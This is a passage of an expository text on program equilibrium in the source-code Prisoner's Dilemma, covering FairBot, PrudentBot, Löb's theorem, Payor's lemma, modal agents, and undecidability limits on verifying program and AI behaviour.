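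An agent that ignores this distinction can lose. Suppose an agent cooperates unless it can prove, within k/2 symbols, that its opponent defects. AntiBot returns D against everyone, because it never uses its input. If the agent found a proof that AntiBot defects against it, a few extra lines would turn that into a proof of φ. For large k, the new proof would fit within k symbols, but φ has no proof that short. So the agent finds no proof and cooperates. With Howard's payoffs, it gets 0 and AntiBot gets 3. FairBot would avoid this loss, because it defects when its search fails.

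### No general shortcut

Setting a time limit removes the halting problem. An agent can find out whether p returns C within a million steps by running p for that long, but it would often like to know sooner.

Suppose a predictor needed at most 500,000 steps to predict the output of any program that finishes within a million. A program could run the predictor on its own code and return the opposite of the prediction. The program would finish in a little over 500,000 steps, so the predictor should predict its output correctly, yet the prediction would be wrong.

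The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, makes the argument precise. For any time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, provided a program can compute f(n) within that limit, there is a yes-or-no problem that can be solved in about f(n) × log f(n) steps but not in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n). The problem used in the proof is to predict whether a given program accepts a given input within the limit. The extra factor of log f(n) accounts for the overhead of simulating a program while counting its steps. The theorem concerns growth in n because a predictor for a fixed, finite set of programs could store all the answers in a table.

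The theorem still allows some programs to be predicted much faster than they run. For n = 10¹², a proof of a few lines replaces a trillion rounds of the summing program's loop. But no method can save as much time on every program, so an agent that analyses arbitrary opponents will sometimes need about as much time as the opponents take to run.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

PA can express its own consistency as ¬□(0 = 1), which means that there is no PA proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this sentence if PA is consistent. The same holds for any consistent system that contains PA and whose proofs a machine can check. Such a system therefore cannot prove that its own proof search, run without a budget, will never find a proof of a falsehood.

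The program G shows why PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The argument about G established that if PA is consistent, G never halts. This argument uses only basic facts about programs and proofs, so PA can prove the same implication. If PA could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G never halts, which a consistent PA cannot do.

An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a system that leaves even one statement unproved is consistent. A proof in PA that some statement has no PA proof would therefore amount to a proof of PA's consistency, which the theorem rules out. So PA cannot prove of any statement that it has no PA proof. For example, PA can easily prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, but not that a search for a PA proof of 2 + 2 = 5 will never succeed. The next case relies on Löb's theorem, which generalises this one.

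This is a problem for an agent whose opponent also searches for proofs, because predicting the opponent may require proving that its search fails. One solution is to reason in a stronger system, such as PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The stronger system can prove that PA's search never finds a falsehood, but it cannot prove the same about its own search. A search with a budget is different because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, PA can prove for each fixed k that no contradiction has a proof of at most k symbols. This needs only a finite check, but the difficulty is then the length of the proof, which a later case discusses.

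In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply a similar idea to verifiers that may answer "don't know". Let A be a verifier that tries to tell whether programs halt on every input. They construct a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always halts, their program runs P on the same two inputs and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, their program halts at once.

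Anyone who assumes that A never makes a mistake can easily prove that this program always halts, because it runs P only after A has certified P. But A can never certify the program itself. If it did, one could run the program on its own source and the record of that certification, and it would have to return something different from its own output.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that, under their strict definitions, an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and as good as a human at reasoning all at once. But the human's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. A second verifier that took this assumption as an axiom could also certify the program, although it could not certify a similar program written about itself.

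### What the theorems allow

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. CliqueBot and DefectBot are both easy to analyse, and the previous case described proofs about entire operating systems. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* argues that one agent cannot use another's source code to determine how the other makes decisions, even if the two are clones. This would make most of the program game literature pointless, but a reply to the post explains that the theorem does not apply to proofs about a particular program.

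The same dispute has arisen over AI safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will do something unsafe. Their argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with an unsafe action in place of the line `return C`. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that safety is impossible. It points out that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

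Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could design one that doesn't. This shows only that the theorems don't make prediction impossible. CSER acknowledges that a complex program can still be too hard to predict in practice.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states more carefully that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably all at once. Practical tools lack at least one of these three properties. Most of the methods in the previous case are incomplete, since they sometimes answer "don't know" about a correct program. Vadhan notes that tools may also handle only certain kinds of program, such as those without unbounded loops, or only certain kinds of specification.

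Another way around the theorems is to choose programs that are easy to analyse. Languages such as Rocq and Idris can check that a program halts before accepting it, but they also reject some programs that would halt. Similarly, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given non-trivial alignment condition, but that a procedure can list models that provably do. A designer can pick a model from such a list without solving the general problem.

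The forum discussion *design implement and verify* adds that Rice's theorem does not apply if we consider only programs that fit in the universe. A machine with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. This is true but of little practical use, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. The problem also becomes undecidable again if one verifier has to cover finite machines of every size, as Gumbau Mezquita shows using Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

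### Deliberately obscure code

These replies work best when the programmer wants the program to be easy to analyse. *design implement and verify* gives an example where the programmer does not, a function that adds two numbers *a* and *b* in a needlessly complicated way. It runs a hidden machine *T* for *a* steps, then returns *a* + *b* − 1 if *T* has halted and *a* + *b* otherwise. So the function always adds correctly only if *T* never halts.

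Suppose T is the program G. If PA is consistent, G never halts, so the function always adds correctly, but PA cannot prove that it does so for every input. PA can still prove that any single sum is correct. For 2 + 3, the proof only has to show that G has not halted after two steps.

Ordinary programs such as calculators are not written this way, and CSER says that making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But an opponent in a program game may have a reason to make that effort. For example, it could submit a program that runs a hidden machine for 10¹² steps, then returns D if the machine has halted and C if it has not. This program always halts, so there is a proof of what it returns, but the proof may be too long for an analysing agent to find.

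The outcome then depends on what the agent does when it has no proof. If it cooperates, the opponent can exploit it by hiding a defection in obscure code, as AntiBot did. If it defects, as FairBot does, obscure code gains the opponent nothing, and an opponent that was going to cooperate gets 0 instead of 2 because the agent could not prove that it would. Programmers who want such agents to cooperate with their programs therefore have a reason to write code that is easy to analyse. A later case describes agents that reward this directly.

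## Two programs that each cooperate if they can prove the other will

AntiBot searches for a proof about its own action. FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent's action, and cooperates if one exists:

```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C on FairBot's source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot obtains its own source code by quining. It cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot always returns C. It defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot, because neither cooperates with it and a sound system cannot prove false statements.

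FairBot is unexploitable for the same reason. It returns C only if PA proves that the opponent returns C. If PA is sound, the opponent then does return C, so the outcome (C, D) is impossible.

This FairBot has no proof budget, so its search may never end. Barasz and colleagues instead define FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is true of the opponents it cooperates with and false of all others. For every opponent X, PA proves

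FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)

This avoids having to keep track of the lengths of proofs. A later case covers agents with budgets, for which a similar result holds.

### FairBot against FairBot

Suppose both players submit FairBot. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and two outcomes look consistent:

- There is a proof that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs then return C, so the proved statement is true.
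- There is no such proof. Both programs then return D, so the statement is false, and a sound system should indeed have no proof of it.

Most people expect the programs to defect. Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what a FairBot with a budget would do in this situation. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would run out of budget and the program would return D.

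The usual reason was an infinite regress. To prove that the second program cooperates, it seems necessary to prove that the second finds a proof that the first cooperates. That requires proving that the first finds a proof that the second cooperates, and so on, and no finite proof could contain every step.

But FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent instead of simulating it, and a proof can show that the opponent's search succeeds without retracing that search. A sentence of arithmetic can refer to its own provability, so one finite proof can cover the whole chain. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so the two FairBots cooperate.

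### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, and his answer led to a more general theorem:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only when it also proves φ, even though anyone who trusts PA believes the sentence for every φ. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

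Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot cooperates by definition. PA can prove this from FairBot's code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so the FairBots cooperate. *Open technical problem*, a forum post by Critch, compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy that people will believe if they believe that believing it would make it come true.

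The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, introduces the proof with a joke argument that resembles it. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then the condition in X is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That is X itself, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

This argument can't be carried out in PA, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic. PA does have a formula for provability, so Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". The argument then shows only that φ is provable, and it needs the assumption □φ → φ to conclude φ.

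Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists the three facts about provability that the proof requires:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. PA can do this by checking the proof of φ line by line.
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation as a theorem inside PA.

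By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". More precisely, PA proves

S ↔ (□S → φ)

Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following:

1. S → (□S → φ), from the definition of S. If S is true, then φ is true provided that S has a proof.
2. □(S → (□S → φ)), by necessitation. Step 1 has a proof.
3. □S → □(□S → φ), by distribution. If S has a proof, then so does "if S has a proof, then φ".
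4. □S → (□□S → □φ), by distribution again. If S has a proof, and "S has a proof" also has a proof, then φ has a proof.
5. □S → □□S, by internal necessitation. If S has a proof, then "S has a proof" also has one.
6. □S → □φ, from steps 4 and 5. If S has a proof, then φ has a proof.
7. □S → φ, from step 6 and the assumption. If S has a proof, then φ is true.
8. S, because step 7 is equivalent to S by definition.
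9. □S, by necessitation. Steps 1 to 8 are a proof of S, so S has a proof.
10. φ, from steps 7 and 9.

*Löb's Lemma* points out that the first six steps don't use the assumption. It also proves the converse of step 6, that if φ has a proof then so does S. So S is provable exactly when φ is, even though S looks much stranger.

### Two different implementations

The argument about FairBot used the fact that both players submitted the same program, so that one sentence described both actions. Barasz and colleagues give another derivation that works for two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and let B be the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. PA proves each of the following:

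1. □A → B and □B → A, from the definitions of the two programs. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from step 1. If both statements have proofs, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate contains all that is needed to prove each statement separately.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 2 and 3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
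5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof of A, which makes FairBot₂ cooperate, and a proof of B, which makes FairBot₁ cooperate. Mutual defection looked consistent only because it was not obvious that these proofs exist.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues show by the same reasoning that two programs will both defect if each defects when it finds a proof that the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise.

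Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player could get 3 only by switching to a program that defects while FairBot cooperates. This is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot doesn't depend on how its opponent's source code is written. Step 1 is the only fact about the two programs that the derivation uses. If one FairBot is in Python and the other in Lisp, or if they number proofs differently, PA can still prove step 1 and the rest follows.

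The two programs can use different proof systems. Suppose FairBot₁ uses PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and FairBot₂ uses PA+¬Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so any PA proof is also a proof in each of them. A PA proof of B therefore makes FairBot₁ cooperate, and a PA proof of A makes FairBot₂ cooperate. PA can prove both of these implications, which gives step 1 with □ still meaning provability in PA.

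However, FairBot₂ is no longer safe against every opponent. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but it isn't sound, because its extra axiom, that PA proves 0 = 1, is false. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, but PA+¬Con(PA) proves that it cooperates, so FairBot₂ cooperates with it.

### Where the result came from

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, which he wrote up in an unpublished draft. The proof grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong between 2010 and 2012.

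Slepnev began with two puzzles. In the easier one, a program searches for a proof that it returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it doesn't. Some readers replied that the search would fall into an infinite regress and the program would return 0. Slepnev had a tentative proof, based on Löb's theorem, that it returns 1.

In the harder puzzle, two programs each cooperate if they can prove that both will take the same action. This formalised a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of Barasz's co-authors, to cooperate exactly when you expect the other player to cooperate if you do and defect if you don't.

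An earlier version without proofs failed because its rule, to cooperate exactly when the two actions match, is impossible to follow against DefectBot. If the program cooperates, the actions differ, so it should have defected. If it defects, they match, so it should have cooperated.

Requiring a proof solves this problem. Against DefectBot, Slepnev's program cooperates if it can prove that it will itself defect. Like AntiBot, it fails to find such a proof and defects. Its action then matches DefectBot's, but it cannot prove this within its budget.

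FairBot's condition is simpler because it concerns only the opponent's action. Barasz and colleagues developed their theory of such agents at an April 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley.

### The search for a more intuitive proof

Critch and colleagues find the standard proof of Löb's theorem unsatisfying, because the sentence S is abstract and hard to relate to what the agents are doing. Their first open problem asks whether a proof could refer to itself instead, along these lines:

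1. This is a proof of φ.
2. So φ has a proof.
3. By assumption, if φ has a proof, then φ is true.
4. So φ is true.

Line 1 is the difficult step. A proof can't establish it by checking its own lines one at a time, because it would need at least one line for each line it contains, plus the three lines at the end. It would have to use a compressed description of itself, as a quine does. In a forum discussion, a critic argued that making this work requires the same machinery as the standard proof, so nothing would become simpler. Critch replied that a longer proof would still be worthwhile if people found it easier to understand, since many are more comfortable with documents that refer to themselves than with sentences that do.

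Critch and colleagues also imagine such a proof between two institutions. Each has adopted a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, and has inspected the other's rules, culture and staff. They then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. The document's only effect is to give each institution the knowledge its policy requires. It isn't a contract and adds no penalties. The argument depends on accurate inspections, which are much harder to ensure for an institution than for a program.

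### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that does a similar job with a much shorter proof:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch published it in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates", and □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if there is a proof that it will. The proof is as follows:

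1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from step 1 by necessitation and distribution. If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption. If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation. The group is provably trustworthy.
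6. x, from steps 3 and 5. The group cooperates.

This proof takes six lines, while Critch counts about 18 for the proof of cooperation that uses Löb's theorem. The shorter proof needs neither internal necessitation nor the self-referring sentence S.

Payor's lemma also applies to groups. Let E be the statement that all three members of a group cooperate, and let □E now mean that each member's own proof system proves E. Each member cooperates if its system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, everyone cooperates, so □(□E → E) → E holds. E then follows by Payor's lemma.

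For two players, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a follow-up by Payor, suggests an agent that cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Let A mean that this agent cooperates and B that its opponent does. The agent's rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B)

Against FairBot, the agent has very little to prove, because □A → B is part of FairBot's definition. The agent therefore cooperates. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates too. The argument does not use Löb's theorem.

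Payor proposed stopping the regress by assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. He wanted an agent that sees that mutual cooperation is possible and chooses it, whereas FairBot cooperates because of a self-fulfilling proof.

One objection is that an agent might cooperate whatever its opponent does. An "if" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that could prove that it does not provably cooperate would have a proof of □A → B, and would therefore cooperate. Payor replies in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* that this can't happen, because PA can never prove that a statement has no PA proof.

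Another comment there proves that the agent is unexploitable. If the agent cooperates, it has a proof of □A → B. PA can prove that the agent found this proof and cooperates, so □A holds. By internal necessitation, □□A holds too. Distribution then gives □B, which means the opponent provably cooperates.

The converse also holds, because any proof of B easily extends to a proof of □A → B. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. As long as □ means provability in PA, Payor's agent makes the same decision as FairBot whenever their opponents respond to them in the same way. The lemma explains more simply why such agents cooperate, but it doesn't add to the opponents they can cooperate with.

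Payor noticed that his constructions were closer to Löb's theorem than he had hoped, and showed that one of them can be used to prove the theorem. He later added that he still thought his constructions had better foundations.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Payor's lemma could be more useful for uncertain agents. Let □x now mean that an agent gives x a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Löb's theorem fails for this kind of belief. *Comparing Payor and Löb*, a 2025 post by Abram Demski, gives an intuitive reason. If the theorem held, believing that one's belief in x would be reliable would amount to believing x. But people can be confident in their judgement about x while thinking that x is very unlikely.

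The proof fails because distribution does not hold. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.91 to x and 0.91 to x → y. Both are above the threshold, but the probability of y can be as low as 0.82. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski observed that Payor's lemma needs only the weaker rule that if x → y is provable, then y is at least as probable as x. This rule is enough because step 2 of Payor's proof applies distribution only to step 1, which is provable.

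Demski was not sure that his assumptions were reasonable. The agent must be able to prove facts about its own probabilities, and such self-reference can lead to contradictions. His axioms are consistent if every statement has probability 1, but such an agent would be useless. He did not show that the axioms remain consistent when contradictions have probability 0.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to fill the gap with a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and others had shown to be consistent. In Kumar's example, three agents have different thresholds for cooperating, say 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. Each cooperates if its confidence that the group is trustworthy is above its own threshold. Trustworthiness now means that everyone would cooperate if the probability of everyone cooperating were above 0.95, the highest threshold. If the lemma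 holds, all three cooperate.

Demski objected that Kumar's argument treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as equivalent, which they are not in Christiano's logic. Let L be the sentence "the probability of L is less than 1". The logic must give L probability 1, which makes L false, but L isn't provable. Kumar uses the equivalence to derive both necessitation and the weaker form of distribution, so the proof has a gap. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was somewhat confused, but stood by some of its intuitions.

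It is still unclear how to turn Payor's Lemma into a decision procedure for uncertain agents. Demski wrote in 2025 that he did not yet know how, and LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility. Demski wants such a procedure because agents that rely on Löb's theorem can be fragile. For the more general decision procedures he considers, whether they cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1.

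### FairBot against CooperateBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main defect. Binmore had argued similarly that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

Others see FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, and it is arguably what makes FairBot fair, since FairBot repays cooperation even when it has no need to. Barasz and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from imagining CooperateBot as a trusting person. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting their friends. The virus could mutate and make the person seriously ill, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they should infect their friends to repay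 the virus for not mutating.

If the virus could predict what the person would do and mutate accordingly, bargaining with it might make sense, but the virus would no longer be a CooperateBot. If the person cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This second point answers much of the moral objection, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about. A player who would feel bad about exploiting CooperateBot doesn't value that outcome at 3.

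This flaw matters when some opponents cooperate unconditionally, but not when both players submit FairBot. It is not simple to fix, because a program can't tell CooperateBot from FairBot just by proving that its opponent cooperates. PrudentBot solves this by also checking what the opponent does against DefectBot.

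## A program that also tests how its opponent treats a defector

CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with FairBot, but CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, whereas FairBot defects against it. PrudentBot, which also comes from Barasz and colleagues, uses this difference to tell them apart:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent_source):
    if (PA proves "the opponent returns C on PrudentBot's source"
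        and PA+1 proves "the opponent returns D on DefectBot's source"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

We call the two conditions the cooperation check and the DefectBot check. PA+1 adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If PA is sound, so are all of these systems.

### Why the DefectBot check needs a stronger system

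FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, since it can't prove any statement to be unprovable in PA. PA+1 can, because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, and a proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent.

If the DefectBot check used PA, PrudentBot would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. For the same reason, PrudentBot would also defect against itself.

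Using PA+1 for both checks doesn't work either. To prove that this version defects against DefectBot, one must prove that PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. That requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 itself cannot do, so this version also defects against itself. The DefectBot check has to use a stronger system than the cooperation check.

### Four properties of PrudentBot

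If PA is sound, PrudentBot has the following properties:

- **It is unexploitable.** Like FairBot, it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it.
- **It cooperates with FairBot.** PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot passes the DefectBot check, and PA can prove that it does. That leaves the cooperation check, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. This is FairBot's own rule, and the argument for two FairBots applies.
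- **It cooperates with itself.** PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore passes its own DefectBot check, and Löb's theorem does the rest.
- **It defects against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so a sound system cannot prove that it defects.

With Howard's payoffs, PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, where FairBot gets 2.

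This could also matter in a population of programs, if searching for proofs slightly reduces a program's payoff. CooperateBot is then the best reply to FairBot, because it also gets 2 but avoids that reduction. As CooperateBots spread, DefectBots can exploit them. PrudentBots make it less attractive to submit CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues suggest studying such populations, but they list whether a PrudentBot with a proof budget exists as an open problem, which is discussed in a later case.

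### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on which statements about its opponent's actions are provable. These statements can be about what the opponent does against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents.

PrudentBot's rule, for example, is that for every opponent X,

PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□(0 = 1) → X defects against DefectBot)

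The second box expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency.

A modal agent has rank 0 if its rule mentions no other agents. Otherwise, its rank must be higher than that of every agent it mentions. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it mentions DefectBot. The ranks ensure that no agent's rule refers back to that agent through a chain of others.

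Every statement about an action must also be inside a box. Without this requirement, an agent could have the rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent defects", and two copies of that agent could not both follow it. An earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge let programs respond directly to each other's outputs, so some pairs had several consistent outcomes or none. Barasz and colleagues show that two modal agents always have exactly one consistent outcome.

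A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they act alike against everyone. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a reworded one.

### Computing outcomes without searching for proofs

To find out what two modal agents do, nobody has to search for a proof. One can evaluate their rules on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ordinary logical words such as "and" and "not" work as usual within each world, and the box looks downwards:

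□φ holds at world n if and only if φ holds at every world below n.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so □φ holds there for every φ, including 0 = 1. It represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. At world 1, □(0 = 1) is false, because 0 = 1 is false at world 0. In general, the axioms of PA+n hold from world n onwards.

Every statement about an action is inside a box, so an agent's action at one world depends only on the actions at lower worlds, and one can fill in a table of actions from world 0 upwards. If φ fails at some world, □φ fails at every higher world, so each box changes its value at most once. Each rule contains finitely many boxes, so each agent's action eventually stops changing. If PA is sound, this final action is the one the agent actually takes.

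In the table for FairBot against itself, every entry is C:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |

FairBot cooperates at world 0 because everything is provable there. It cooperates at world 1 because it cooperated at world 0, and so on. There is therefore no first world at which FairBot defects, which rules out mutual defection.

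For PrudentBot against FairBot, the table must also include what FairBot does against DefectBot:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot check | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and so proves even that DefectBot cooperates. The DefectBot check excludes world 0 because it covers only worlds where PA is consistent, which start at world 1. A check that used PA alone would include world 0, so FairBot would fail it from world 1 onwards.

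CooperateBot fails the check eventually:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot against DefectBot | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot check | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The only world below world 1 is world 0, which the check excludes. At world 2, the check covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects from world 2 onwards.

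The world at which an action settles also shows how strong a system is needed to prove it. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot settles at world 2 and is provable in PA+2 but not in PA+1. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that for any pair of the agents they define, some PA+n determines the outcome.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that does these calculations. According to Critch and colleagues, it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents. It was also used in discovering PrudentBot. Before that, Barasz and colleagues had found only Masquerade, an agent that had most of the desired properties but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has since formalised the theory of modal agents in Lean.

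### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

It may seem odd that PrudentBot decides how to treat an opponent by asking about a game against DefectBot, which neither player submitted. But Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that X has rank 0 and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot:

1. FairBot cooperates with X, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
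2. PA can then prove that FairBot finds this proof, and so that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
4. X's rule uses only the statement "the opponent cooperates with X", which is provable in both cases. X must therefore treat both opponents the same way, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one reader still found the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". The post's author suggested an agent that would instead check whether its opponent cooperates if the agent provably cooperates and defects if the agent provably defects.

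This agent defects against CooperateBot, but it also defects against FairBot. Everything is provable at world 0, so FairBot cooperates with every opponent there, including a defector, and therefore fails the second condition from world 1 onwards. The author later noticed that the proof of cooperation needed an extra consistency assumption.

Adding that assumption to the agent's rule would not help. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent can reason about its own action without raising its rank, so the theorem covers every agent of this kind.

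### Why there is no best modal agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding a best program even among modal agents, which ignore arbitrary features of their opponents' source code.

TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot and FairBot each get 1. To get TrollBot to cooperate, an agent has to accept a payoff of 0 against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. So every agent misses out on some opponent's cooperation because of how it acts against other agents.

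JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It acts like FairBot against everyone, but its code contains FairBot's source instead of its own. A program that cooperates with that exact FairBot source and defects against everything else gets 3 against JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because a modal agent that cooperates with FairBot must cooperate with JustBot too. The property that prevents modal agents from exploiting JustBot also lets them cooperate with each other despite differences in wording.

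WaitFairBot exploits the fact that a modal agent looks only a limited way up the chain of worlds. For a chosen number K, it cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The consistency condition fails at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot is indistinguishable from DefectBot at those worlds.

For any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, we can choose K large enough that its defection has settled by world K. Before world K, WaitFairBot acts just like DefectBot, so the agent defects against it at world K. WaitFairBot cooperates at a later world only if its opponent cooperated at every earlier world from K onwards, so it never cooperates with this agent.

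Under the rule as Barasz and colleagues state it, WaitFairBot also defects against a copy of itself, because both copies defect at world K. If the rule instead requires only that PA+(K − 1) is consistent, WaitFairBot cooperates with itself and still never settles on cooperation with the agent above.

A similar program, WaitDefectBot, behaves the same way at low worlds but always ends up defecting. For any modal agent, K can be set high enough that the agent cannot distinguish the two programs, although it should cooperate with only one of them.

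### Are such opponents likely?

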